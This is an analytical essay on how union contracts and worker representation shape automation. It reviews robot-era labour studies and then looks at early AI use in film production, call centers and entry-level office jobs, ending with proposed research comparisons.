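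Surveys don't record rents directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred them from the wages within each group. In their model, the lowest-paid members of a group earn no rent, so their wages fall only because firms need the group less. Any extra loss among better-paid members is lost rent. When one group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another, its average wage fell by about 19 percent relative to the other group's, but its 30th-percentile wage fell by only about 15.3 percent. The 3.7-point difference, divided by the 10 points of lost tasks, implies that the lost jobs had paid about 37 percent more than the group's average job.

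Some jobs pay more because they are unpleasant or dangerous, and adjusting for this reduces the estimate to 28 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo also ranked jobs by other signs of rent, such as how rarely workers quit and how much they lose after a layoff. The groups most exposed to automation had moved out of the jobs that ranked highest. They conclude that automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than the workers' opportunity cost.

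Automation's cost savings raised US productivity by about 3 percent over the whole period, but workers moved into jobs where an extra worker was worth less to the employer. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that these losses offset 60 to 90 percent of the gain, leaving a net gain of 0.3 to 1.3 percent.

The 35 percent figure is partly an assumption, because Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that the automated jobs paid 35 percent more than average when they calculate how many tasks each group lost. Without that assumption, the estimated task losses would be larger, and the rent estimated from the same wage data would be about 27 percent. The assumption is at least consistent with the main estimate.

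The study is less informative about union pay, because union contracts are only one source of the rents it measures and it has no separate estimate for union jobs. The union premium is probably well below 35 percent, since even the raw gap in median weekly earnings between union and nonunion workers was about 20 percent in 2025. Unions were also shrinking for other reasons during these decades. Among men in the American private sector, membership fell from 34 percent in 1973 to 8 percent in 2007, according to figures cited in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025). If unions collapsed in the same industries that bought the most machines, some of the lost premium could be due to weaker unions rather than automation. The results support the idea that high pay attracts automation, but they can't be used to estimate how much a film crew's union rates add to that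 effect.

### Protecting workers and protecting jobs

A union can protect current workers without preserving their jobs for the workers who come after them. The New York newspaper printers' 1974 job guarantee did this, and a rule against layoffs has the same limit. To preserve a job for later workers, a contract has to require a person to do the work. The East Coast dockworkers' contract, for example, requires an operator for each yard crane that is serving a ship.

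*Technological Change and Unions* (Huetsch, 2024) offers the clearest American evidence on who gains and who loses. It compares metropolitan areas with strong and weak unions from 1980 onward, focusing on routine manual jobs, which follow set instructions and are easier to automate. The comparisons adjust for each area's industries and workforce in 1980 and for its later exposure to robots.

Employment in routine manual jobs fell faster at first where unions were stronger. On average, routine manual workers' share of employment fell by 6.2 percentage points between 1980 and 1990. In areas near the top of the range for unionization, it fell by about 2.5 points more than in areas near the bottom. The less unionized areas then partly caught up, and by 2019 the gap was only about 1 point.

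Young workers bore more of the decline. By 1990, the proportion of routine manual workers who were under 30 had fallen by about 4 percentage points more in the highly unionized areas, a difference equal to 11 percent of its 1980 level. Young workers' wages also fell relative to older workers' wages in these areas, but this difference had disappeared by 2010.

Huetsch thinks firms in unionized areas cut hiring before the machines arrived. Suppose a factory has 100 workers, five of whom retire each year, and expects to need only 80 once it installs new machines in four years. If layoffs are cheap, the factory can replace everyone who retires and lay off 20 people when the machines arrive. If a union makes layoffs expensive, the factory can stop hiring now and reach 80 without laying anyone off. The factory ends up with 80 workers either way, but with a union it shrinks sooner and has an older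 workforce.

The ages of the workers fit this explanation. In 1990, the shortage of workers in highly unionized areas was greatest among those under 30. By 2010 it was greatest among those under 50, as we would expect if the people firms didn't hire in the 1980s were still missing from these jobs 20 years later. Layoffs spread across all ages would not have produced this pattern.

The main weakness is that Huetsch measures unionization as an average for 1995 to 2005, after the employment changes he uses it to explain. New hires are less likely to be union members than long-serving workers. If a city's factories stopped hiring in the 1980s for some other reason, such as foreign competition, the remaining workforce would have been older and more unionized by 1995, even if the union had no effect on hiring. Huetsch reports that his results hold with earlier measures, but these go back only to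 1986, after most of the decade's hiring decisions.

In Huetsch's model of the economy, a strong union reduces existing routine workers' losses from automation by up to 4 percent of lifetime consumption and increases new routine workers' losses by up to 2 percent. It also leads some young people who would have taken factory jobs to enter occupations that firms aren't automating, which pushes down wages there. The machines still take over only factory work, so this isn't diversion.

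### Works councils in German factories

The best evidence on what happens inside a workplace comes from Germany. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) studies works councils, which employees elect to represent them in a particular plant. A works council doesn't negotiate wages, but it can veto a dismissal unless a labor court overrules it, and it has a say over working hours and monitoring. In 2015, about 41 percent of German workers were in a plant with a works council.

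Findeisen and colleagues followed 17,721 production workers in 718 plants, some of which installed robots for the first time between 2015 and 2018. They matched each worker in a plant that installed robots with a similar worker in a plant that never used them. The two workers were in the same industry and type of occupation, and their plants either both had a works council or both lacked one. The researchers then compared how robots changed workers' chances of staying at their plant where there was a council and where there wasn't.

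In plants with a works council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay after robots arrived than matched workers in plants without robots. Robots made no such difference in plants without a council. The effect is large, since only about 12 percent of all the workers left within three years. Older workers benefited most. Production workers aged 55 and over were about 2 points more likely to have any job if their plant had a council, because those who lost their jobs in plants without one often stayed unemployed. Councils also prevented pay cuts for people in routine manual jobs, whose pay ended up about 3.5 percent higher than it would have been without a council, but they didn't raise the average wage.

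Findeisen and colleagues found that works councils made workers more likely to stay only where employers could easily replace them. They compared plants by the number of vacancies per job seeker in the occupations they employed, and councils had this effect only in the quarter of plants with the most job seekers per vacancy. In the rest, plants without a council kept their workers just as often, presumably because new ones would have been hard to hire. A clause that protects workers may therefore show no effect during a hiring boom, until the industry shrinks, as film employment has.

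The plants with works councils also hired fewer new people around the time the robots arrived. Their total employment changed by about as much as in plants without councils, so the councils affected who held the jobs rather than the number of jobs. In Huetsch's American cities, the number of jobs also fell sooner. The difference may arise because works councils cooperate more with management than American unions do, or because the German study covers only three years after the robots arrived and firms may take longer to shrink.

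Findeisen and colleagues found that plants with and without works councils were about equally likely to adopt robots and had about the same number per worker. However, the robots in plants with councils were more often large, productive machines that work behind a safety fence. These plants also trained a larger share of their staff during the change, by about 14.5 percentage points, and their productivity grew faster afterward. The researchers suggest that when dismissals are costly, only the more productive machines are worth buying. There is little other evidence that protecting workers changes which machines an employer chooses. This evidence comes from fewer than 200 plants, and the researchers treat this part of the study as descriptive.

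Plants with councils may also differ from those without in ways the matching can't capture, since a council exists only if employees ask for one. Another problem is that firms that adopt robots often grow at the expense of competitors that don't, as Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) point out. If a robot plant takes customers from the plants without robots that it is compared with, workers at those plants will lose jobs because of robots too, and jobs at the robot plant will look safer than they are. This would bias the main result only if it happened more among plants with councils than among those without, and nobody knows whether it did.

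### Comparing European countries

Studies of whole countries find a similar split between current and new workers. In *Robots and Unions*, Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2022) combined labor surveys from 27 European countries and the United States for 1998 to 2019. They grouped people by country, sex, age and education, and tested whether changes in the number of robots affected industrial employment differently where a larger share of employees belonged to a union.

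Overall, one more robot per thousand workers in a country went with a rise of about 0.7 percentage points in the share of people in industrial jobs. The effect on young people depended heavily on union membership. The study's estimates imply that where 20 percent of employees are union members, one more robot per thousand workers raised industrial employment by about half a percentage point, both for people under 35 and for those aged 35 to 54. Where 60 percent are members, the same increase in robots reduced it by about 2.6 points for the younger group and 0.3 points for the older one. Workers with little education also lost industrial jobs where unions were strong, while university graduates gained them.

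This doesn't mean that strong unions left more young people unemployed. As robots spread, unemployment among people with little education stayed low in the highly unionized countries and fell from a higher level to about the same level in the less unionized ones. Young people who didn't get factory jobs may have found other work or stayed in education.

Haapanala and colleagues warn against reading their results as cause and effect. A country with a growing car industry, for example, will both buy more robots and hire more workers. When they used robot adoption in similar countries to reduce this problem, the estimates were in the same direction but less certain. The loss of industrial jobs among young and less educated workers held up best.

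Haapanala and colleagues also measure unions only at the national level. Union membership is very low in France, for example, but French unions have much more bargaining power than that suggests. A larger study, *Mitigating the impact of robotisation on the European labour markets* (2026), uses data on 24.5 million workers in 15 European countries and measures both the share of workers whose pay a union negotiates and the share who are members. This should better reflect the power of unions like those in France, although an agreement that sets only pay would still count the same as one that limits machines.

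Lewandowski and Szymczak (2024), in *Automation, Trade Unions and Atypical Employment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about unions. They studied job quality in 13 EU countries between 2006 and 2018, dividing each country's workers into 30 groups by age, gender and education. Robots increased the share of people who wanted more hours, or who had temporary or part-time jobs but wanted permanent or full-time ones, by about 1.2 percentage points on average. The increase was smaller in groups with more union members. Laws that make dismissal harder had no such effect, so the protection seems to come from bargaining.

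These findings are compatible with the ones about young workers. Lewandowski and Szymczak measure bad jobs as a share of all workers, which leaves out a young person who was never hired by a factory and has no other job. Strong unions could improve the jobs that remain while employers create fewer new ones. The study's measure of union strength is also imprecise, because it divides a general social survey into 30 groups per country, some of which have few people.

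Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that robots reduced manufacturing employment in Germany but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Existing workers stayed with their employers and took on new tasks, while young people entering the labor market bore most of the adjustment. According to Haapanala and colleagues' summary of the study, manufacturing workers exposed to robots were twice as likely to stay with their employer in regions with stronger unions.

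All these studies have serious weaknesses, but different ones. Huetsch's is timing, the German plant study's is the choice of comparison workers, and the country study can't separate the effect of unions from other differences between countries such as Sweden and Poland. These problems are unlikely to have all produced the same split between current and new workers. I therefore put more weight on the shared conclusion, that unions protect existing workers partly at the expense of new ones, than on any single estimate of the effect's size.

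### When robots weaken unions

Automation can also change how many workers belong to a union. Agnolin and colleagues studied regions of 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018. Official regional figures on union membership are rare, so they estimated them from a large survey and census data. Regions with more exposure to robots lost union members because the industries that adopted more robots, which tended to be highly unionized, shrank as a share of employment. Membership within each industry didn't clearly fall.

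Agnolin and colleagues report that a typical increase in exposure to robots, about 17 robots per 100,000 workers, reduced union membership by 34 percent of a standard deviation. That is only about 0.18 percentage points, roughly what the average region lost every six months anyway. The standard deviation is small, about half a point, because it includes only the variation that remains after adjusting for lasting differences between regions and national changes over time.

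Balcázar (2022), in *Unions and robots*, also found that unionization fell as robots spread in the United States between 2004 and 2014. He argues instead that robots make skilled workers more productive, which gives them less reason to spend time on union activity. If that were the main cause, membership would have fallen within the industries that bought robots, and the European data don't show that.

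If robots reduce union membership, researchers who use membership to explain the effects of robots can mistake a result for a cause. Suppose two regions start with equally strong unions, and one loses half its factories to automation. A researcher who measures membership afterward will find weak unions in the region with heavy job losses, and might conclude that strong unions prevent job losses. Using membership data from before the robots arrived would avoid this, but good data from that period are often missing.

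Agnolin and colleagues also found that manufacturing industries with more union members in 2002 later adopted more robots. Union pay may have encouraged employers to automate, but big factories are also easier to organize and to automate, and the study can't separate these explanations. The German plants, which were compared within the same industries, showed no link between worker representation and robot adoption.

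### Why union membership can't stand in for a task boundary

None of these studies looks at what the contracts allow machines to do.

| Study | How it measures workers' power | Which technology it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | No union measure; rents from any source | Robots, software and dedicated machinery |
| Huetsch | Share of routine manual workers with a union, by metropolitan area | Automation of routine manual work |
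| Findeisen and colleagues | Whether the plant has a works council | A plant's first robots |
| Haapanala and colleagues | Union membership in the whole country | Industrial robots |
| Lewandowski and Szymczak | Union membership by age, gender and education | Robots, software and databases |
| Agnolin and colleagues | Union membership by region and industry, as the outcome | Industrial robots |

All of these union measures put a screenwriter and a storyboard artist on the same film in the same category, because both have a union contract. They also group dockworkers in Los Angeles, whose employers are allowed to automate ship cranes, with dockworkers in New York, whose employers are not. If contract lines determine the order of automation, these measures can't show it.

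Union membership also combines effects that work against each other. A union's pay premium encourages the employer to automate, a rule against layoffs encourages it to hire fewer people, and a ban on the machine prevents automation. For example, suppose the premium raises the chance that an employer automates a task by 10 percentage points in every union workplace, and a fifth of those workplaces have a clause that lowers it by 50 points. Unions would appear to have no effect on average, even though automation would be 10 points more likely than without a union in four-fifths of the union workplaces and 40 points less likely in the rest.

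Haapanala and colleagues come closest to describing how unions respond to automation. They distinguish unions that welcome it, unions that oppose it and unions that reluctantly accept it to save jobs in the long run. They expect white-collar unions to be the most welcoming, because new technology usually increases demand for their members' skills. But they don't record which response each union chose, so their results can't show whether opposing automation works better than bargaining over it.

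A better study would start with the contracts. Researchers could read a few thousand and record whether each one bans a machine, sets a minimum crew, removes the employer's saving from automation or only requires notice. They would then need to find out which tasks each employer automated and when. This is harder, because official surveys record whether firms use robots or AI but rarely which tasks they use them for.

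The lack of task data also explains why these studies provide almost no evidence about diversion. Huetsch shows that costs can shift from older workers to younger ones in the same occupation, and Agnolin and colleagues show jobs moving between industries. Neither study shows a machine taking over one task because a contract protected another. The use of fence-guarded robots in German plants suggests that workers' power can affect which machines employers choose, but it isn't evidence that this power can affect whose jobs the machines replace.

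### From robots to AI

Robots are an imperfect guide to AI even in factories. Lewandowski and Szymczak also tested the effect of software and databases, which resemble AI more than robots do, and found no robust effect on bad jobs, so a result for robots may not hold even for other technology of the same period. This doesn't mean AI will be harmless, because the software that companies bought between 2006 and 2018 couldn't write a script or draw a storyboard.

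Robots mostly replaced manual work in industries with strong unions, while AI can do the most in office and professional jobs, where few American workers have a union. With AI, the shift Agnolin and colleagues found could therefore go in the opposite direction. If AI eliminates jobs in finance and computing while nursing and construction keep theirs, the share of workers with a union could rise without unions recruiting anyone.

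The most important difference between AI and robots may be speed. Factories added robots over decades, so many could shrink by not replacing people who retired. If AI halves the number of people needed for a job within two years, a firm that loses 5 percent of its staff a year would still have about 40 workers too many for every 100 it started with. A rule against layoffs would be very expensive for that firm, and employers would try harder to remove such rules or would stop hiring much earlier. In Huetsch's explanation, firms cut hiring as soon as they expect to need fewer people, so hiring could fall before AI is good enough to do the work. Payroll records of young workers in jobs exposed to AI are the natural place to look for this.

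Film crews would probably get less protection than the factory workers in these studies. The German councils protected people who had been at the same plant for at least two years, but studios hire most crew members for one production at a time. An illustrator with 20 years of experience is therefore in much the same position as a young German looking for a first factory job. The main exceptions are people with steady jobs, such as Apple's 17 in-house effects workers, whom limits on layoffs could protect much as they protect factory workers.

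## Where AI has taken over tasks so far

If union contracts determine which tasks AI takes over first, it should have taken over crew tasks that the contracts leave open, such as effects and concept art, before scripts and performances. Studios have now described enough uses of AI for a rough check, though they choose which uses to describe. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, writes that media companies are coy about AI because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights.

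### What studios have used AI for

Netflix has disclosed the most about its use of AI. In July 2025 its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said the company had used AI to create a building collapse in Buenos Aires for the Argentine series *El Eternauta*, and had finished the sequence ten times faster than usual. A year later Netflix announced that it had used generative AI on about 300 titles in the first half of 2026 (Lang, 2026, *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*). Most of this work was in post-production, but Netflix described uses "from concept and pre-visualization through post and delivery". Pre-visualization is a rough animated plan of a scene, so it overlaps with storyboarding.

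Many of the 300 titles could have only a few AI shots. Netflix named three: an Indian drama, a Brazilian drama and the American documentary series *The American Experiment*. It said it had used AI for crowds, historical battles and establishing shots. *The American Experiment* has 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", which Sarandos said took half the time and half the money of other methods. He said many productions would otherwise have left out such shots because they couldn't afford them.

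Whether effects artists lost work depends on whether Netflix would have made the same shots without AI. Suppose it would pay for 10 battle shots in a series at $20,000 each, or 30 at $10,000 each with AI. Suppose also that artists' pay makes up 80 percent of the cost of a conventional shot and half the cost of an AI one. The artists then earn $160,000 without AI and $150,000 with it, a small loss. But if Netflix would have made all 30 shots anyway, their pay falls from $480,000 to $150,000. Netflix has an obvious reason to prefer the account in which AI made the extra shots possible, and nobody outside the company can check it.

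Task boundaries in American union contracts had little to do with most of these cases. American crew agreements don't cover productions made in Argentina, India and Brazil. Netflix hasn't said who made the shots for *The American Experiment*, and most outside effects companies have no union contract.

AI also moved into concept art and illustration early. In 2023 Marvel used AI-generated images in the opening titles of *Secret Invasion*. Method Studios, the effects company that made the titles, said no artist had lost a job as a result. IATSE's contract had no AI terms at the time and would not have bound an outside company anyway. By 2024, artists on other films were telling the New York Times, in the article that Artdaily republished, that they saw more and more AI-generated illustrations on their jobs. The coverage clause has applied to union illustrators since August 2024, but there are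 no public figures on how many of them studios now hire.

In sound, the editor who had described the iZotope software to the Times also said that generative AI let someone with almost no training do most of the same clean-up. The makers of *The Brutalist* (2024) used AI to correct vowels in its actors' Hungarian lines. The film's editor said they had first tried re-recording the difficult sounds with the actors and then with other performers, but neither worked. AI replaced a few hours of studio work, but the sound editors still had to fit the new sounds into the scene.

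In dubbing, a contract clause written for one kind of AI can give little protection against another. The American actors' new consent rule for dubbing covers replicas of the on-screen actor, so it probably doesn't apply when a studio uses a generic machine voice. In March 2025 Amazon began AI-aided dubbing on 12 licensed films and series that it said nobody would otherwise have dubbed. Later that year it withdrew AI-generated English dubs of several anime titles after viewers and voice actors complained, and the audience complaints helped the voice actors more than any contract clause did.

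Scriptwriting has one well-known case, at a company without a writers' contract. The company behind *CoComelon*, a children's cartoon on YouTube, laid off most of the show's seven or eight writers and several artists over about a year. A former employee told the Times that executives had openly discussed using AI to help write the show. The company said it had no current plans to replace the writers with AI. No studio bound by the writers' contract seems to have announced anything similar.

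| Task | Documented use | Contract term | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects shots and crowds | Netflix, about 300 titles in early 2026 | Mostly none: foreign productions or outside companies | Disputed; Netflix says it would have cut many of the shots |
| Concept art and illustration | *Secret Invasion* titles; AI images on film jobs by 2024 | None in 2023; coverage clause from August 2024 | No count |
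| Dialogue | Clean-up tools; *The Brutalist* | Coverage clause for union sound editors | No count |
| Dubbing | Amazon, 2025 | Probably none for generic voices | Amazon says it added dubs; voice actors objected |
| Make-up | Two Tyler Perry films, by early 2024 | No AI terms yet | Fewer hours for make-up artists |
| Scripts | Reported discussions at *CoComelon* | None; non-union writers | Most writers laid off, but the company denied replacing them with AI |

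### Whether open tasks went first

As predicted, nearly all publicly known uses of AI are on open tasks or on work that no American contract covers. Without contract limits, we would expect AI to take over scripts early, because writers have the highest exposure score of any film craft, and on Upwork demand for content writing fell while demand for video work grew. At non-union *CoComelon*, writers were among the first to lose their jobs. The big studios must pay a writer in full for fixing a machine's draft, and their announced uses of AI are in effects, which is consistent with contracts steering AI toward open tasks.

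There are at least two other explanations. Executives like to tell investors about cheaper effects, and anyone can see an effects shot on screen. A writer who drafts a scene with a chatbot leaves no visible trace, so AI may already do far more script work than has been publicly reported.

Effects also cost much more than scripts. Suppose a film spends $30 million on effects and $1 million on its screenplay. Cutting the effects bill by 5 percent would save $1.5 million, more than the studio would save by getting the script for free. A studio in that position would start with effects even if the writers' contract put no limits on AI. The argument is weaker for a cheap television drama, where writing is a larger part of the budget.

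The foreign productions give a little evidence on whether the American writers' limits pushed AI into effects work. If they had, we would expect to see more AI in scripts, and less in effects, in productions the limits don't cover. The limits don't apply to a series made in Buenos Aires, yet Netflix still used AI there for effects. However, Netflix owns Eyeline, a studio that develops effects tools for its productions around the world, so the American limits could have influenced which tools Netflix built and then used everywhere.

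### Actors who stay while the crew shrinks

If protection is shared, a rule that keeps a human actor in a scene should also keep the crew who work around the actor. The evidence so far is mixed, even for the crafts that seemed safest.

Tyler Perry, who acts in his own films, disclosed in 2024 that he had used AI in two of them instead of relying extensively on make-up artists. This spared him hours in the make-up chair for scenes in which his character had aged. AI took over the most skilled part of the make-up work, and a limit on synthetic actors would not have prevented this, because Perry still performed the role. He called for regulation to protect jobs.

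Eyeline's method may affect more crafts. Фильм Про's *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, a Russian trade report on a conference in Turin, describes a talk by Mohsen Mousavi, a vice president at the studio. Eyeline films the actor and then uses AI to change the location, crowd, lighting and camera position, rather than generating whole shots from a written prompt. Mousavi said generative models can do 60 to 70 percent of the work, and that films depend on the rest.

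A production that works this way still needs an actor, a costume, make-up and somebody to record the sound. It needs fewer people to find and dress locations, fewer background performers, and less time from lighting technicians, because someone at a computer can relight the scene later. If a scene takes two days on location with 60 crew members, it uses 120 days of work. Filming the actor on a plain stage for one day with 25 people would use 25 days of work and still comply with the actors' contract.

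A production can hire voice actors without hiring a set crew. In January 2026 TIME released *On This Day... 1776*, a series of short films about the American Revolution from director Darren Aronofsky's AI studio. Union actors recorded the voices and AI generated the pictures. The actors' union could reasonably count that as work for its members, but there was no set for grips or costumers to work on. Netflix has also been hiring for INKubator, which its job listings called a "GenAI-native animation studio". After Lang's publication reported on the listings, Netflix described it as an "artist-led animation incubator" and said that Netflix Animation Studios would keep using traditional techniques.

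The limits on synthetic performers probably keep some crew members employed, mainly those who work directly with the actor's body and voice. The limits do much less for the people who build, light and photograph the set. They took effect only in July 2026, so there is no record yet of a production that hired a crew because of them.

### Film jobs since 2022

American film employment has fallen by more than AI could plausibly explain. According to Politano, movies and television lost nearly a third of their jobs over four years. The decline continued this year, with the film and sound recording industries losing 3,600 jobs in June while the whole economy added 57,000 (Manfredi, 2026, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*).

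Los Angeles has done worse. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports a county analysis that found an average of 92,454 payroll jobs in the industry in 2025, 36.3 percent below the 2022 peak and 21.3 percent below 2019. The drop since the peak works out to about 53,000 jobs. Payroll counts leave out many freelancers and don't separate illustrators from grips, so they can't show whether the crafts with weaker AI terms lost more.

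Much of the fall in scripted production in Los Angeles County came before studios had useful video generators. TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024* reports that 157 scripted productions filmed in the county came out in 2024, down from 228 in 2022. A 14 percent drop in 2024 implies about 183 in 2023, so about 45 of the 71 lost productions were gone before OpenAI first showed its video generator, Sora, to the public in February 2024.

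The Los Angeles region's share of scripted releases fell from 21.9 percent in 2022 to 18.3 percent in 2024, according to SHOOTonline. If it had kept its 2022 share, about 188 productions would have filmed there in 2024. So of the 71 productions it lost, around 40 reflect a smaller industry and around 31 reflect work that went elsewhere.

Relocation matters more if we count only cinema films and look at a longer period. The county's analysts attribute more than three-quarters of the 52 percent fall in cinema film production between 2019 and 2025 to lost market share. LAist reported that Los Angeles County's share of American film and television jobs fell from 35 to 27 percent during 2023, and that no single rival city had gained the lost jobs.

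Much of the film and television work moved abroad. *Hollywood Spends More Than Half of Its Film Budgets Outside the US* (Fuster, 2026) reports on a study that several unions commissioned, and Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* gives the study's figures for the major studios. The share of their film cast and crew who worked on movies shot at least partly in the United States fell from 72 to 43 percent, and the equivalent share for television fell from 86 to 58 percent. If the studios had employed the same number of people throughout, the film figure alone would mean 40 percent fewer workers on such movies, even if no tasks were automated. The unions want a federal tax incentive for production, so they have a reason to stress relocation, but the county's figures also suggest that work moved away.

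Filming on location in Los Angeles fell by another 4.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to 4,171 shoot days, according to *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026). This happened even though California's larger tax credit had sharply increased the number of subsidized productions. Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, places the drop amid an international decline in production spending, which suggests that demand is weak abroad too.

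The streaming figures are slightly more consistent with AI replacing workers. Los Angeles County's share of American streaming series fell from 34.6 percent of 260 in 2019 to 23.6 percent of 414 in 2025, but its output rose from about 90 series to 98, with a smaller workforce. AI could explain some of that, but so could shorter seasons and the collapse in cinema film production, which uses the same workforce.

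Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital part of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. The comparison is useful, but offshoring would produce the same pattern, because digital work such as visual effects can be done in another country.

Writers also lost work, although they had the strongest pay protection against AI of any film craft. The Writers Guild counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42 percent fewer than in the season before. The strike explains part of the drop, and studios were also ordering fewer series. Job counts are therefore weak evidence of how much work AI has taken over, whether or not a contract protects that work.

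The possibility that productions will relocate also limits what a crew union can demand. Cathy Repola, who runs the editors' local, told members in 2024 that if everyone in the bargaining unit refused to use AI, "the productions wouldn't be made here in this country". Studies since then make her concern look reasonable, although they can't show that stricter AI terms would have moved any particular film.

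### Looking back at a 2024 forecast

In late 2023, the consulting firm CVL Economics surveyed 300 leaders of entertainment companies for *Future Unscripted* (2024), which the Animation Guild and other groups commissioned. Three-quarters of them said that AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. From the answers, the firm estimated that AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs by 2026, including about 118,500 in film, television and animation.

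The film industry has lost more than 100,000 jobs, which is close to the forecast but does not confirm it. Employment peaked in October 2022, so a large part of the loss came before the survey. The forecast also included jobs that AI would consolidate, not only those it would eliminate. CVL Economics itself helped write the 2026 county analysis that attributes most of the fall in Los Angeles film production to lost market share.

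The survey's ranking of crafts has held up somewhat better. About a third of the leaders expected AI to displace sound editors and 3D modelers within three years, and only about 15 percent expected the same for storyboard artists and illustrators. Netflix says it uses AI most in post-production. The low figure for illustrators now looks doubtful, because many artists soon reported AI images on their jobs. The leaders answered before the crew had any AI terms in its contracts, so their ranking, which already put post-production near the top, mostly reflects what they thought the software could do.

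### Call centers and young office workers

Outside film, call centers are the best-documented case of a job that AI can do well. Worldwide headcount is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest. Before these eight quarters, it had not fallen year over year in any quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Of the call center workers in middle-income countries who change jobs, only 10.8 percent move into the better-paid technical and customer roles that are still growing.

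Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, reads the evidence differently. In Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, he argues that AI "is fueling" the expansion of overseas call centers. AI might make it easier for companies to move calls abroad, for example by helping agents there with language. Both accounts could be right for a while, if companies first moved calls out of rich countries and then began to automate them everywhere. Revelio Labs' figures come from worldwide headcounts, so jobs that moved from one country to another should already cancel out.

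Nobody seems to have tested whether union contracts have slowed AI's takeover of call center work, but a test should be possible, at least in the United States. The Communications Workers of America represents call center staff at AT&T and Verizon, while T-Mobile's are mostly non-union. A researcher could compare what share of calls each company's software handles without an agent. The result would only be suggestive, because the companies differ in many other ways and each also sends calls to outside firms.

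Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for changes that affected a whole firm. A revision later that year put the decline at 16 percent. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

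Critics doubt that AI caused all of this. Frank and colleagues found that prospects in occupations exposed to AI began to worsen before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Higher interest rates and a correction after heavy hiring in technology could explain the timing. They explain the split by age less well, since a firm that needs less software should eventually cut its older programmers too. But firms usually stop hiring before they lay people off, so an ordinary downturn could also produce the age gap.

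More recent figures suggest that white-collar hiring has been slow. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers who made the estimate attribute the gap to hires that companies never made, and suggest AI as one possible cause. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

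European surveys found much less change in the work itself. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. About 12 percent used generative AI in their jobs, ranging from under 3 percent in some countries to about a quarter in others. People who use AI may already be in jobs that are changing, so Henseke compared similar occupations across countries with different adoption rates. The comparison found no clear effect on whether workers reported losing tasks or gaining new ones.

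That result covers a very early period. In the United States, the share of workers who use generative AI on the job rose from 26 percent in late 2024 to 43 percent in early 2026, and the systems they use can now finish much longer tasks. Henseke also cites Danish research in which about 8 percent of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks, rising to 17 percent where the employer promoted AI. The research found no effect yet on earnings or hours.

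Henseke found that among people in equally exposed jobs, those with more say in workplace decisions were more likely to use AI, perhaps because workers trust a tool more when they helped decide how to use it. A say in decisions isn't the same as a task boundary in a contract, but the finding is a reason not to assume that stronger worker representation always slows AI adoption. The screenwriters' contract, which lets writers use AI and keep their full fee, could also encourage AI use.

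### What the crew union is studying

To learn more before it negotiates again in 2027, IATSE appointed Jillian Arnold as its first Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer in October 2026 (IATSE, 2026). Arnold is a video engineer who led the local for production sound, video and projection workers. She also chaired the union's AI subcommittee in the 2024 negotiations, so she knows the weak terms of that deal and how the union came to accept them.

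On December 4 IATSE (2026) announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for trustworthy AI. The partners plan to study how AI affects jobs, crafts, working conditions, privacy and creative work, and to develop practical responses. Ziyaad Bhorat, a vice president at the foundation, said most of the technology industry's work with Hollywood had focused on studios and famous talent, and that the partners would start with below-the-line crew. They haven't published a method or timetable, and the contract has less than eight months to run.

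Surveying members would be the quickest option and would help the union choose its demands. It would be a poor way to learn whether task boundaries in contracts matter, though, because members can report the AI they see but rarely know about the jobs studios didn't offer.

### A comparison that could isolate a contract line

Researchers could test whether a task boundary keeps AI from taking over the work it protects by comparing assistant directors, whose contract bans AI from doing their work, with production coordinators on the same productions, whose contract doesn't. If software took over the coordinators' scheduling but not similar work by assistant directors, the contract would be the most likely reason.

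Researchers could compare storyboards for films with storyboards for commercials, whose copywriters usually have no union, to see whether union contracts divert AI use to non-union work or protect that work too. In a hypothetical example, studios and advertisers might both have used AI for 5 percent of storyboards in early 2023, and advertisers might now use it for 30 percent.

| AI's share of film storyboards now | Difference from commercials | Most likely explanation |
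|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | None | Sorting: the writers' limits made no difference to storyboards |
| 45 percent | 15 points higher | Diversion from scripts onto storyboards |
| 15 percent | 15 points lower | Shared protection |

However, a studio hopes to sell a film for decades and worries about its copyright, while a commercial may run for six weeks. This difference alone could slow AI's spread in films and be mistaken for shared protection. To check, researchers could also track a task that scripts barely affect, such as adding people to a crowd. If AI's share of crowd work were also 15 points lower in films, copyright or caution would better explain the storyboard gap. Researchers would also need to confirm that the artists' own AI terms were similar in films and commercials.

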